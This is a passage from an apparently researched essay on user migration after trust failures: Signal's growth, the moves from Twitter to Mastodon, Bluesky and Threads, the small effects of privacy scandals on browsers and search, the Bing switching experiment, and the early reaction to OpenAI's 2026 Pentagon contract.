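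Signal is now larger than it was before 2021 but remains small beside WhatsApp. AppGoblin's *Signal Private Messenger* shows 199.3 million Android installs in August 2026, with 459,000 added in a week. That weekly figure is about 60% higher than Sensor Tower's weekly count for all phones just before the January 2021 rush, though the two firms may count differently. Rough figures from the marketing site Backlinko, a secondary source, put Signal at 70 to 100 million monthly users and WhatsApp at more than three billion, which would make Signal about 2 to 3% as large.

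The best evidence of lasting growth comes from the Netherlands, where the research firm Newcom has repeatedly asked people which apps they use. *Tussentijdse update Nationale Social Media Onderzoek 2025* (van der Veer, Bloemert and Lohuis, 2025), which reports Newcom's June 2025 survey of 1,536 people, found that Signal had doubled from 0.9 million to 1.8 million users since the start of the year, while WhatsApp had grown from 13.5 million to 13.7 million. Signal also lost people quickly. While 12% of respondents were using it, another 5% had used it and stopped, so more than a quarter of those who had tried it had given it up.

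By early 2026 Signal had overtaken Telegram in the Netherlands, with 2.3 million users to Telegram's 2.1 million, according to heise online's *Signal*. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, attributed the Dutch growth to awareness of data protection, distrust of large technology companies and geopolitics, and did not point to any one scandal. Signal was also leading Finland's Google Play download chart for communication apps, and in January it had briefly passed WhatsApp in Denmark's. Such charts overstate the change, since an app that nearly everyone already has gets few new downloads.

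According to Newcom, 93% of Dutch Signal users also used WhatsApp. The other 7% were about 160,000 people, or roughly one for every 86 Dutch WhatsApp users, and some of them may never have used WhatsApp.

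## From Twitter to Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads, 2022 to 2026

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in late October 2022 and renamed it X the next year. After the purchase, roughly two million people moved to Mastodon, the federated network that had attracted hardly any Facebook users in 2018. Fewer than half of them remained active, according to *Eventful migration* (Tkacz, Cámara-Menoyo and Zhang, 2025).

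Timing helped Mastodon. State of Digital Publishing notes that Bluesky, a similar service, launched only in February 2023 and was invitation-only for about a year. Threads, from Facebook's parent company Meta, followed in July 2023. So for a few months the best-known alternative to Twitter was decentralized, unlike the best-known alternatives for people who had been unhappy with Facebook or WhatsApp.

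### How Mastodon works

A newcomer to Mastodon starts by choosing a server. Suppose Tomás, a biologist, joins a server for scientists. That server holds his account, and its administrators decide what he may post. To follow a journalist on another server, he looks up her address, which combines her name and her server's name. His server sends hers a request, and her server then sends him each new post. His replies travel back the same way. This works because all the servers use ActivityPub, a common set of rules for exchanging posts.

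Tomás can read public posts from his own server and from the people he follows elsewhere, but not everything on the network. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) explains that Mastodon also has no advertising and no system that recommends posts, and that volunteers and donors keep it going. If Tomás dislikes his administrators' decisions, he can move to another server and still reach the same people. In the inequality for leaving, federation lets a user keep nearly all of the network value N when changing operator. It doesn't reduce the N he loses by leaving Twitter, because most of the people he knows there have no Mastodon account.

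### Why people left Twitter

For most of the people who left Twitter, the trust failure was a values failure. Musk dismissed about half of the company's roughly 7,500 employees, announced that users could pay for the badge that had marked verified accounts, and told the remaining staff to commit to his plans or leave. A researcher interviewed by MediaWell said looser moderation had led to spikes in misinformation and hate speech, and that the feed had begun to favor paid content. The badge change was also a reliability failure, since a badge anyone could buy was poor evidence of who was behind an account.

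People joined Mastodon in bursts that followed the news. *Straddling Two Platforms* examined 19,919 people who gave a Mastodon address in their Twitter profile. About 7% joined Mastodon in the week from April 25, 2022, when Musk's purchase was announced, and 76% joined between October 27 and November 22. On days when more tweets about Musk and Twitter spread widely, more people signed up (correlation 0.74). The data end in November 2022, so they miss anyone who joined later.

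Later waves went mostly to other services. Tkacz and colleagues report that people moved to Bluesky and Threads when Brazil's supreme court banned X in 2024, and to Bluesky after Musk campaigned for Donald Trump and X changed how blocking works. Jonathan Bellack of Harvard University told Fortune (2024) that people had been drifting away from X for months. He wondered whether they were leaving because of their beliefs or because the service had got worse. In the inequality, beliefs raise T, while a worse service raises A, the alternative's relative advantage. A user whose feed has filled with spam may leave without feeling betrayed, so attributing every departure from X to lost trust would overstate its effect.

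### How the move spread

Many of the people who left announced their new Mastodon address on Twitter. One group of researchers tested whether these announcements prompted others to join Mastodon. They identified about 75,000 Twitter users with active Mastodon accounts and fitted a model of the kind used for infectious disease. In the model, "susceptible" people have not yet joined Mastodon, "infected" people have joined and may influence their followers, and "recovered" people no longer have that influence. Recovered people can become infected again, for example by repeating the announcement.

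The model's central quantity is the reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, where β is the number of people one announcer reaches in a day and γ is the share of announcers whose influence wears off each day. The movement grows when R₀ is above 1. If each announcer reached half a person a day and stayed influential for nine days, R₀ would be 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The researchers estimated 4.57, and the model's curve differed from the actual running total of migrants by about 8% on average.

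A good fit does not prove that people influenced one another, because they were all reacting to the same events. For example, the migration picked up again in its third week, after Musk's ultimatum to his staff. The main calculation also included only people who eventually joined Mastodon, so the 4.57 figure describes how fast the idea spread among people willing to move, not how many other Twitter users might have followed.

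The R₀ estimates for separate communities on Twitter are more informative. They ranged from 1 to almost 12 across the 44 largest, and the move tended to spread faster in communities that devoted more of their tweets to Mastodon. A group that talks a lot about leaving can partly solve the coordination problem that keeps groups of friends on WhatsApp, because each member learns that the others are going too. Even so, only about 30% of the follower links among these 75,000 people on Twitter also existed on Mastodon when the researchers collected their data.

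### How much attention moved with them

Jeong, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon*, distinguish permanent migration, in which a user gives up the old account, from attention migration, in which a user keeps both accounts but becomes inactive on the old one. They matched accounts by searching Twitter display names for Mastodon addresses, and the profiles of people on ten Mastodon servers for Twitter addresses. They followed the 10,011 people they found this way from late October 2022 to January 2, 2023.

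They describe three phases:

- **Protest, until November 22.** Daily activity on Twitter fell steadily among these users, while activity on Mastodon climbed steeply.
- **Adaptation, until December 20.** Mastodon use surged again after Twitter suspended several prominent journalists and Mastodon's own Twitter account.
- **Return, from December 20.** Activity on Mastodon declined after Musk said he would step down as chief executive once he found a successor.

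Over the whole period, more users shifted their attention toward Twitter than toward Mastodon, and the group as a whole wrote about 1.1 million tweets and 0.6 million Mastodon posts. Tkacz and colleagues found a more even split in a smaller sample of 1,286 people, who posted about 137,000 times on Twitter and 140,000 times on Mastodon between March 2022 and February 2023. Both teams found that most users continued to use both platforms.

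*Straddling Two Platforms* also checked whether people tweeted less after they joined Mastodon. In a sample of about 2,000 users, 98.5% had tweeted in the month before they joined and 99.1% tweeted in the month after. Their average fell by about 5%, from 478 tweets a month to 452. One month is a short time to give up a habit, and the sample came from Twitter profiles, so it excludes anyone who had already deleted their account.

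The largest study suggests that few people who joined Mastodon left Twitter entirely. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) matched 136,009 Twitter users to Mastodon accounts and, according to Tkacz and colleagues, found that 2.26% of them, or about 3,000 people, deleted their Twitter accounts. Jeong and colleagues' data also suggest that leaving was rare. They dropped 266 of their original 10,333 people (2.6%) because either the Twitter or the Mastodon account was no longer accessible, so at most 266 could have deleted Twitter by January.

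People who moved to Mastodon lost the contacts who stayed on Twitter, and also some of those who moved. *Straddling Two Platforms* mapped who followed whom among its migrants. Those who joined after October 2022 had an average of 15.2 links to one another on Twitter and 9.2 on Mastodon. They were also more fragmented on Mastodon, where they formed 1,141 clusters, many of them presumably tiny, compared with 278 on Twitter.

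### Academics, who moved as a group

Academics had some of the best chances of making the move work, since they know one another through their fields and many left together. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2026) used a volunteer-compiled list of academics on Mastodon to track their posting for a year. Although these early adopters were well connected to one another, most posted less after an initial surge or went back to Twitter.

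Wang and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that estimates how likely people are to drop out at each point in time and which traits raise or lower the risk. People who interacted with users on many other servers tended to stay longer, as did members of servers devoted to one topic. People with a large presence on Twitter were much more likely to drop out. In terms of the inequality, they had the most network value to lose. A researcher with 200 followers, most of them colleagues, might rebuild that audience on a server for the field, but one with 50,000 followers could not.

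Wang and colleagues expect later, less organized attempts to face even greater barriers. That may be right for Mastodon, but many academics did later leave X for Bluesky. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) studied this move among 300,000 academic users between 2023 and early 2025 in *Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky*. By August 2025 Bluesky was the platform of choice for scientists, according to Ars Technica's *Bluesky now platform of choice for science community* (2025). Bluesky newcomers don't have to pick a server, which lowers the switching cost S, and by late 2024 many of their colleagues were arriving at once, which lowered N. Scientists also had two more years of grievances against X, so ease of use can't fully explain the move.

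### Which rival people chose

Matching usernames provide some evidence of where Twitter users went. In *Reputation Transfer in the Twitter Diaspora*, Radivojevic, Adams and colleagues (2024) searched three other services for 117,919 usernames from older collections of Twitter data. They found 7,740 on Threads, 1,019 on Mastodon and 380 on Truth Social, the network Trump founded after Twitter banned him.

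Identical names are an imperfect guide, since different people can share a name and one person can use several. *Flocking to Mastodon* found that 72% of the migrants it identified had kept their Twitter username, so Radivojevic and colleagues could have missed more than a quarter of the people who went to Mastodon. Correcting for that would raise the Mastodon figure to about 1,400, still less than a fifth of the Threads figure. A larger problem is that a Threads account takes its name from the user's Instagram account. Many people may have joined Threads because Instagram invited them, without wanting to leave Twitter.

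About 87% of the people with a matching account elsewhere still had their Twitter account in April 2024, compared with about 65% of a randomly chosen group. Radivojevic and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people who open accounts on new services are more active on social media overall. Many of the old usernames in the comparison group probably belonged to people who had lost interest years before Musk took over.

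Users with many followers on X were more likely to have an account elsewhere. Their follower counts on X and Threads were strongly correlated (0.70), but the researchers found no such link for Mastodon or Truth Social. The published version, *User migration in the Twitter diaspora* (2025), reports the same result. An established audience was thus easier to rebuild on Threads, where Meta could offer newcomers their Instagram contacts. A volunteer network has no comparable base, which fits Klemperer's argument that the owner of a network can afford to win early customers.

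### Crowding onto a few servers

A decentralized network can concentrate again if most of its users choose the same operator. The migrants in *Flocking to Mastodon* spread unevenly over 2,879 servers, with an average of 47 migrants each. Tkacz and colleagues report its finding that newcomers tended to join the largest servers. People arriving from commercial services often sign up with the biggest server, mastodon.social, because it is the easiest choice. *Straddling Two Platforms* cites a 2019 study that found 52% of users were on 10% of the servers.

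That concentration still leaves many operators. If the 2019 proportions held for the 2,879 servers in *Flocking to Mastodon*, half the users would be on about 290 servers, while one company runs X. Tomás could also leave an overgrown server without losing his contacts. The most active newcomers in *Flocking to Mastodon* settled on smaller servers.

Volunteers' limited capacity also spread users across servers. Jeong and colleagues report that several prominent servers, including mastodon.social, temporarily stopped accepting registrations because of the influx of new users. Among the ten English-language servers they studied, three general-purpose ones held 59% of about 797,000 users. Yet a fifth of the migrants they identified were on infosec.exchange, an information security server that held only 6% of the users. Security specialists may be more likely to list both their Twitter and Mastodon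 accounts, but the figure fits Wang and colleagues' finding that topic-specific servers retain users better.

Bluesky is much more concentrated. An independent host can store a user's account while the user keeps using the Bluesky app, but most people have not chosen this. In the week of November 9 to 15, 2026, 138,076 people opened accounts and 4,357 accounts, about 3%, went to an independent host, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026). Eurosky, a European host, had 40,302 accounts. State of Digital Publishing says most users will find Bluesky much like the centralized services they are used to.

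Threads is centralized. Meta began letting users share their posts with Mastodon servers in 2024, but it hosts every Threads account and controls the app.

### How large the three services are

Meta announced in June 2026 that Threads had reached half a billion monthly users (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Threads app now has half a billion monthly users*). Hutchinson (2026), in *Threads reaches 500 million user milestone*, wrote that this was close to the size of X. In October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Threads had overtaken X in monthly users, though Meta gave no figure (Ehsan, 2026, *Meta's Threads Now Has More Monthly Users Than X*). These reports imply that X has somewhat more than 500 million monthly users, and the table's last column uses 500 million as a rough yardstick.

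| Service | Who holds the accounts | Earlier size | Most recent size | Size compared with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon | Thousands of separate servers | About 2 million arrivals after October 2022 | More than a year later, almost 1 million more active users than before | About 0.2%, counting only the added users |
| Bluesky | Mostly the Bluesky company | 15.12 million monthly users at its peak | Under 5 million monthly users a year after the peak; 2.74 million accounts active in one week of November 2026 | Under 1% |
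| Threads | Meta | 400 million monthly users in January 2026 (Apptopia) | 500 million in June 2026 (Meta) | About equal in June, larger by October |

The Bluesky peak and the drop below 5 million come from a forum post, *Bluesky falls below 5 million monthly active users, marking a 67% decline*, which cites a public tracker. Anders_S (2026) argues in *Bluesky tappar användare* ("Bluesky is losing users") that such declines are natural, because everyone who opens an account counts as active at first and most never use it again. Mastodon went through the same thing. This explains a sharp drop soon after a surge, but unused accounts leave a monthly count after a month, so a decline that lasts a year must include people who used Bluesky for some time and then stopped.

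The figures for Threads are disputed. Platformer's *Are the Twitter clones in trouble?* reported Apptopia's estimates that daily users had fallen 61% since October 2024, while monthly users had slipped only from 400 million to 388 million. Meta called the report "objectively false" and pointed to an eMarketer forecast that Threads would grow by about 20% in 2026. Outside firms estimate use from samples, whereas Meta can count its own users but has an interest in a large total. The two accounts could be partly compatible, since someone who opens Threads once a month after seeing a post on Instagram adds to the monthly figure but hardly at all to the daily one.

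Apptopia found that use of X had been flat or falling too. By late November 2026, however, people were spending nearly 40% more time on X than at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *X user time rises nearly 40% since January, newsletter finds* (2026). The figure comes from Sensor Tower via Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helped finance Musk's purchase. Even if it is too high, it is hard to reconcile with a mass departure four years after the trust failure.

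### Reddit and Lemmy

Reddit is a useful check on this pattern. In 2023 it announced fees for outside developers who used its data, which threatened the independent apps many people used to read the site. Thousands of its communities closed for a few days that June in protest, and some members moved to Lemmy, a federated discussion service. Tkacz and colleagues describe the departures as smaller than those from Twitter. Leaving should have been easier for Reddit users than for Twitter users, because most Reddit users talk to strangers under pseudonyms and have few personal contacts to lose. But much of Reddit's value lies in its large crowds and years of old answers, which stayed on Reddit. By the end of 2024 Reddit had more than 100 million daily users, while Lemmy had tens of thousands of monthly users. EconoTimes reports that time spent on Reddit in the United States fell about 10% in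 2026, too late to have much to do with the protest.

### Whether a small community counts as success

Supporters of decentralized networks can reply that market share is the wrong test. Mastodon has no investors to satisfy, and donations can support a network of a million people as well as one of a hundred million. People who wanted to talk about astronomy without advertisements or Musk can do so there. A reader of the forum post on Bluesky's decline wrote that it was fine if federated services did not grow all the time. In Ars Technica's account, the marine biologist David Shiffman, who had trained more than 2,000 early-career scientists to use Twitter, wanted a place where scientists could do that work again, which does not require half a billion users.

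This is a good reply on behalf of the people who stayed. Mastodon gained almost a million active users, and the gain lasted more than a year. No decentralized service gained as many from Facebook or WhatsApp. Mastodon also gives other users somewhere to go if X, Threads or Bluesky fails them. *Straddling Two Platforms* argues that people could adopt Mastodon quickly in a similar crisis if joining became easier.

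The reply is weaker as an answer to concentration. A network with well under 1% of X's audience puts little pressure on X to behave better, and the service that grew to rival X belongs to Meta, the company at the center of the Cambridge Analytica and WhatsApp episodes. Advertisers put more pressure on Twitter than its departing users did, since about half of its 100 largest advertisers had reportedly left by the end of November 2022. Growth in a future crisis is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues found that users with large Twitter followings, who could have brought the most people with them, were the most likely to abandon Mastodon.

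## Browsers and search engines after privacy scandals

People can switch from Google's Chrome browser to Firefox without anyone else switching, whereas contacts kept people on Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter. Websites look much the same in both browsers, Firefox can import bookmarks and saved passwords, and the move is free and takes a few minutes. Changing search engines is even easier, because the browser's settings list several to choose from. In the inequality for leaving, T + A > S + N, the network value N is therefore close to zero and the switching cost S is small.

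Browsers and search engines are the closest older parallel to AI assistants because all three have little network value. Google, which dominates the browser and search markets, has had several well-publicized privacy failures. Users who minded had free alternatives that advertised their privacy: Mozilla's Firefox, the Brave browser, which blocks trackers by default, and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not build profiles of its users. If losing trust were enough to make people switch, many should have switched to these products.

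### What people did after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Some described PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained users' data from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook, Apple and other companies. Common Dreams (2016) cited a Pew survey in which 87% of US adults knew of the revelations.

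Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, tested whether Edward Snowden's 2013 surveillance revelations changed what people searched for on Google. They had people rate the sensitivity of 282 search terms, using questions such as how likely a term was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. They then tracked the terms in eleven countries with Google Trends, which shows how popular a term is relative to other searches. Comparing risky and harmless terms helped them distinguish a change in what people searched for from a change in how much they searched. In one version of the paper, searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%.

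Catherine Tucker, who also worked on the Bitcoin wallet experiment, thought there were many reasons to expect no effect, according to her note in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. The effect was real but modest, and it may have been brief. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) pointed out that it appeared only in the United States, and called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". The legal scholar Jonathon Penney, whose work Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* describes, put the decline in earlier studies of Google searches at about 5% and noted that it lasted only a few months.

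Penney studied Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects such as terrorism. Their monthly views rose from about 2.2 million to 3.0 million over the 16 months before the disclosures. Within two months they were back at 2.2 million, according to the Reuters account that Common Dreams quotes, and 14 months later they had settled below 2.5 million. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have inflated the figure just before the drop. Changing search engines would not explain a fall of this size, since they all lead to the same Wikipedia pages. Some people apparently responded to surveillance by looking up less, without leaving a service or protesting to it.

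Hardly anyone changed search engines. MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), which averages monthly estimates from the analytics firm StatCounter, shows DuckDuckGo's US share rising from 0.02% in 2012 to only 0.12% in 2014. In the same two years, Google lost 1.5 percentage points and Bing gained 1.3, but the PRISM documents also named Bing's owner, Microsoft.

StatCounter estimates that Firefox's share of desktop browsing worldwide fell from about 22% in January 2013 to 20% a year later, while Chrome's rose from 38% to 47%. Chrome's growth slowed in the second half of 2013, but Firefox's share kept falling.

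### Incognito, cookies and Firefox's own dispute

| Year | Event that year | Google, US | Bing, US | DuckDuckGo, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Last full year before Snowden | 81.7% | 8.6% | 0.02% |
| 2014 | First full year after Snowden | 80.2% | 9.9% | 0.12% |
| 2018 | Cambridge Analytica | 86.8% | 6.8% | 0.70% |
| 2020 | Incognito lawsuit begins | 88.0% | 6.6% | 1.62% |
| 2021 | Google postpones its cookie plan | 88.1% | 6.0% | 2.42% |
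| 2024 | Incognito settlement terms; Google drops its cookie plan | 87.7% | 7.4% | 1.99% |
| 2026, to September | | 85.4% | 9.5% | 1.73% |

These are MPG One's yearly averages. Worldwide, Google's share never left the range between 89.8% and 92.6% in any year from 2010 to 2026.

In June 2020, Chrome users sued Google over Incognito mode, which leaves no browsing history on the user's device but does not hide the user from websites. They said Google kept collecting their data through its advertising and analytics tools, which many websites run. Google agreed to settle in late 2023. Under the terms filed in 2024, it promised to destroy or anonymize billions of records and rewrite the notice shown when an Incognito window opens. Chrome had about 63% of web use in the month of the lawsuit and 65% a year later, according to the analytics firm W3Counter.

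DuckDuckGo's best years came around this time, as its US share rose from 1.15% in 2019 to 2.42% in 2021. That rise is the strongest candidate for a privacy effect in search, but it also followed Google's decision in March 2019 to add DuckDuckGo to Chrome's menu of search engines. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the growth came from privacy concerns and how much from convenience. DuckDuckGo had its own trust failure in 2022, when it emerged that its browser let some Microsoft trackers through. The company began blocking them that August, and its US share slipped from 2.40% in 2022 to 1.93% in 2023. People who choose a service for its privacy may be quicker than others to leave over it, though a change of half a percentage point could have other causes.

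Third-party cookies are small files that let advertising companies track people across websites. Apple's Safari began blocking all of them in 2020. Google announced that January that Chrome would phase them out within two years, but it postponed the change three times. In July 2024 it decided to ask users to choose instead, and in April 2025 it dropped that plan too. Five months later, StatCounter put Chrome's market share at a record 71.86%, and Sims, in *Google Chrome dominance grows, hits record 72% market share*, attributed the latest rise mainly to a slight decline in Safari. If people chose browsers by how they treated trackers, Safari should have gained on Chrome.

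In February 2025, Mozilla published terms of use for Firefox that gave it a broad license to use whatever people typed into the browser, and it removed an old promise never to sell their data. It rewrote the terms within days, explaining that it needed the license only to make the browser work. Firefox's share fell from 3.85% in the third quarter of 2025 to 3.65% a year later, according to TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic. Firefox had already been losing share for 15 years, so this decline does not show that the dispute drove users away.

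The latest figures depend on who does the counting:

| Browser | StatCounter, September 2026 | Cloudflare, third quarter of 2026 | Wikimedia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 65.6% | 68.6% | 53.9% |
| Safari | 18.7% | 17.8% | 25.1% |
| Firefox | 2.9% | 3.7% | 6.2% |

StatCounter relies on code embedded in websites, which privacy tools often block, so it probably undercounts people who care about privacy. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, counts visits to its own sites, and its readers may differ from the public. Brave identifies itself to websites as Chrome, so it is missing from all three columns. The company says more than 100 million people use the browser each month. PPC Land described the shares of privacy-focused browsers such as Brave and DuckDuckGo's as modest.

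StatCounter's figures show Chrome's share falling by six points between September 2025 and September 2026. That drop may not be real, because Cloudflare's data show Chrome gaining 2.1 points of mobile traffic over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Safari lost about as much, and TechnologyChecker's *Safari Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) notes that iPhones' share of web traffic fell too, so people were changing phones more than browsers.

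Search Engine Land reported Cloudflare's 2025 estimate that Google sent websites nearly 90% of their search traffic and DuckDuckGo sent 1.2%. DuckDuckGo's *New Search Engine Market Share Data from Cloudflare and Wikipedia* recommends Cloudflare's method but acknowledges that Google dominates by every method. Google's recent losses in the United States went mostly to Bing, whose worldwide share has grown by about 63% since 2023, after Microsoft built an AI assistant into it. A better or newer product seems to have led more people to switch than any of the scandals did.

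### Paying people to leave Google

Market shares cannot explain why people stay with Google. They might prefer it, find switching a nuisance, misjudge the alternatives, or never think about it. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026, first released in January 2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues separated these explanations with a field experiment on Google and Bing. They recruited American desktop users in March and April 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used from two weeks before the experiment until two months after it began. The analysis covers 1,461 people, 96% of whom started with Google. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to four groups.

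| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches early on | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | 1% | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which default they wanted and guided them through the settings | 1.9% | 2.5% after two months |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 60% during the two weeks | 22% after two months |
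| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 73% during the two days | 40% from four weeks on |

The active-choice result rules out the idea that most Google users stay only because it is the default. Only 1.2% of them chose Bing when they had the settings page open and instructions available. Among Bing users, 14% moved to Google when asked to choose, which suggests that some had been using Bing only because it came with their browser.

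After two weeks of using Bing, participants faced the same choice as the active-choice group, with no money attached, and about a third stayed with Bing. The two groups differed only in their experience of Bing. In the exit survey, 66% of those who chose to stay said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Most Google users prefer Google, but many had judged Bing without using it.

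The default-change group was paid $10 to use Bing for two days and then got no reminder to switch back. Among those who took the offer, 66% of searches were still on Bing after a week and 46% after two months. Of those who kept Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. Habit had favored Google in the same way before the experiment.

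Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these choices. They estimate that switching costs are negligible but that 34% of users are permanently inattentive, meaning they stay with their default even if they would prefer something else. The inequality for leaving does not apply to these users because they never compare its two sides. A scandal could make their T large, but this would have no effect unless the scandal also made them stop and choose.

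The payments show roughly how large T would have to be for everyone else. The median Chrome user would need $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or about $7 a month. An offer of $1 brought Bing's share to 31%, while $25 brought it only to 74%. So a fairly mild loss of trust could move perhaps a third of Google's users if they believed the alternative was more trustworthy and something prompted them to act. News reports about surveillance do not provide the prompt and explanation that the researchers' offer did.

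Worse search results had a limited effect on how much people used Bing. For some Bing users, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page, putting the most relevant at the bottom. These users noticed the worse results and rated Bing lower, but their use of it fell by only 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error (the true drop could be as large as 9 points).

Google users who took the $10 offer initially rated Google above Bing on privacy, by 0.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. After two weeks with Bing, that gap had narrowed by almost 0.5, although the researchers had told them nothing about how either company handled data. People seem to judge a service's privacy partly by how familiar it is, which gives the incumbent an advantage in trust as well as in habit.

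The experiment provides limited evidence about trust failures. Bing also collects user data, so the experiment measured willingness to try a rival search engine, not specifically a private one. The participants were paid survey-takers who used desktop computers and were better educated than the average American. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, part of the company that owns Bing, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

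### What choice screens changed

Regulators have tried to weaken defaults by making companies ask users which product they want. Microsoft agreed in 2009 to show European Windows users a screen offering rivals to its browser, Internet Explorer, and launched it in March 2010. The European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, counted 84 million browser downloads through the screen by November 2010. Microsoft then left the screen out of a Windows update, and about 15 million users did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. Mozilla said that daily Firefox downloads fell by more than half during the gap and recovered when the screen returned. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for the omission.

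That gap is good evidence that the screen produced downloads, but Firefox's worldwide desktop share still fell from 32% in January 2010 to 19% in January 2015, while Chrome's rose from 6% to 52%. Those figures cover more than Europe, and Chrome was on the ballot too. Google could also advertise Chrome on its own search page, the most visited in the world.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, brought browser choice screens to phones in March 2024. According to Apple's *About the browser choice screen in the EU*, iPhone owners see the screen when they first open Safari after updating, and a browser needs at least 5,000 EU iPhone downloads in the previous year to be listed. Android shows its screen mainly on new or reset phones. If the user picks another browser, Chrome usually stays at the bottom of the Android home screen, while on newer versions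 of iOS the chosen browser takes Safari's place.

Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, used that difference to measure the screens' effect. They compared weekly counts of Firefox's daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. From 15 months after the law took effect, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iPhones than it would have had without the screens, and 12% more on Android. The iPhone effect was about 12% in the first month and rose in steps, including a jump in early 2025 after Apple had removed the "Not Now" button and required people to choose.

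That jump coincided with the dispute over Firefox's terms of use. The comparison can't show whether the dispute drove users away from Firefox everywhere, because a loss shared by all countries would cancel out. It does show that a change to one screen outweighed any extra distrust in Europe.

All of this comes from Mozilla's data, and two of the researchers work for Mozilla, so we don't know how other browsers fared. Mozilla's announcements also report growth. CyberInsider reported Mozilla's claim that daily iPhone users had grown by 99% in Germany and 111% in France, and Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* says that people have picked Firefox six million times through the choice screens. Selections overstate lasting use, as downloads do. Firefox averaged about 4.8 million daily mobile users in the EU over the four years, and the study's combined long-run effect for both operating systems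 was 26%, which implies about a million extra daily users. Presumably some of the six million already had Firefox, and others tried it and went back to their old browser.

In *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026), the European Commission credits the Act with giving users more control over their devices and lists choice screens among the changes the Act has brought about. The Commission concedes that the Act has not reached its full potential.

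The doubling of Firefox on iPhones fits with the finding that only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing when asked. Bing's share in the active-choice group rose from 0.7% to 1.9%, more than doubling. A choice screen can greatly increase the use of a service that starts near zero while barely affecting the dominant one. Firefox still has under 1% of mobile browsing worldwide, according to StatCounter.

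### Why trial and defaults did more than scandal

Allcott and colleagues also simulated several policies. A choice screen when people first install Chrome would raise Bing's share by 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points, but would leave consumers worse off by $73 each a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. Making Bing the default at first and asking people to choose some time later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers almost no worse off, since they would choose after trying both. Google pays about $26 billion a year to be the preset search engine on browsers and phones.

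No scandal has produced a shift close to those numbers. DuckDuckGo's share in the United States grew by 0.1 percentage points in the two years around the Snowden disclosures, and by 1.3 points in the two years to 2021, when it was also newly listed in Chrome's search engine menu. The comparison is rough, because the experiment paid volunteers and the simulations depend on their assumptions. But the trials lasted only two days or two weeks, while DuckDuckGo's gains took years. Unhappy users who never try an alternative don't learn anything that would make them switch.

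Scandals may still matter by changing companies' default settings. Apple blocked third-party cookies for every Safari user, including the many who had never heard of them. PPC Land notes that niche browsers also pioneered protection against fingerprinting, which recognizes a device by its settings, and that Apple has now turned on such protection by default in Safari. Users of small privacy-focused browsers can thus bring protection to people who never switch.

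Most people in Zou's survey had already tried a second AI assistant, whereas most of Allcott's participants had hardly used Bing. The barrier that protected Google is therefore already low between ChatGPT, Gemini and their main rivals. It remains high for open-weight models that people have to download and run themselves, since few have tried one and hardly any devices come with one enabled by default.

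## ChatGPT after OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026

On Friday, February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the US military's classified networks, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use. The next day, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often as on Friday.

Users who objected to the contract saw it as a values failure, and leaving ChatGPT was unusually easy. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were free, and the users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* in late 2025 had rated ChatGPT and Claude about equally. In the inequality for leaving, T + A > S + N, the network value N and the switching cost S were small, as they are for most chatbot users, and the quality gap A was close to zero. Even a modest loss of trust T should therefore have been enough to make people leave.

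### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic that fall to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

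On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of national security systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

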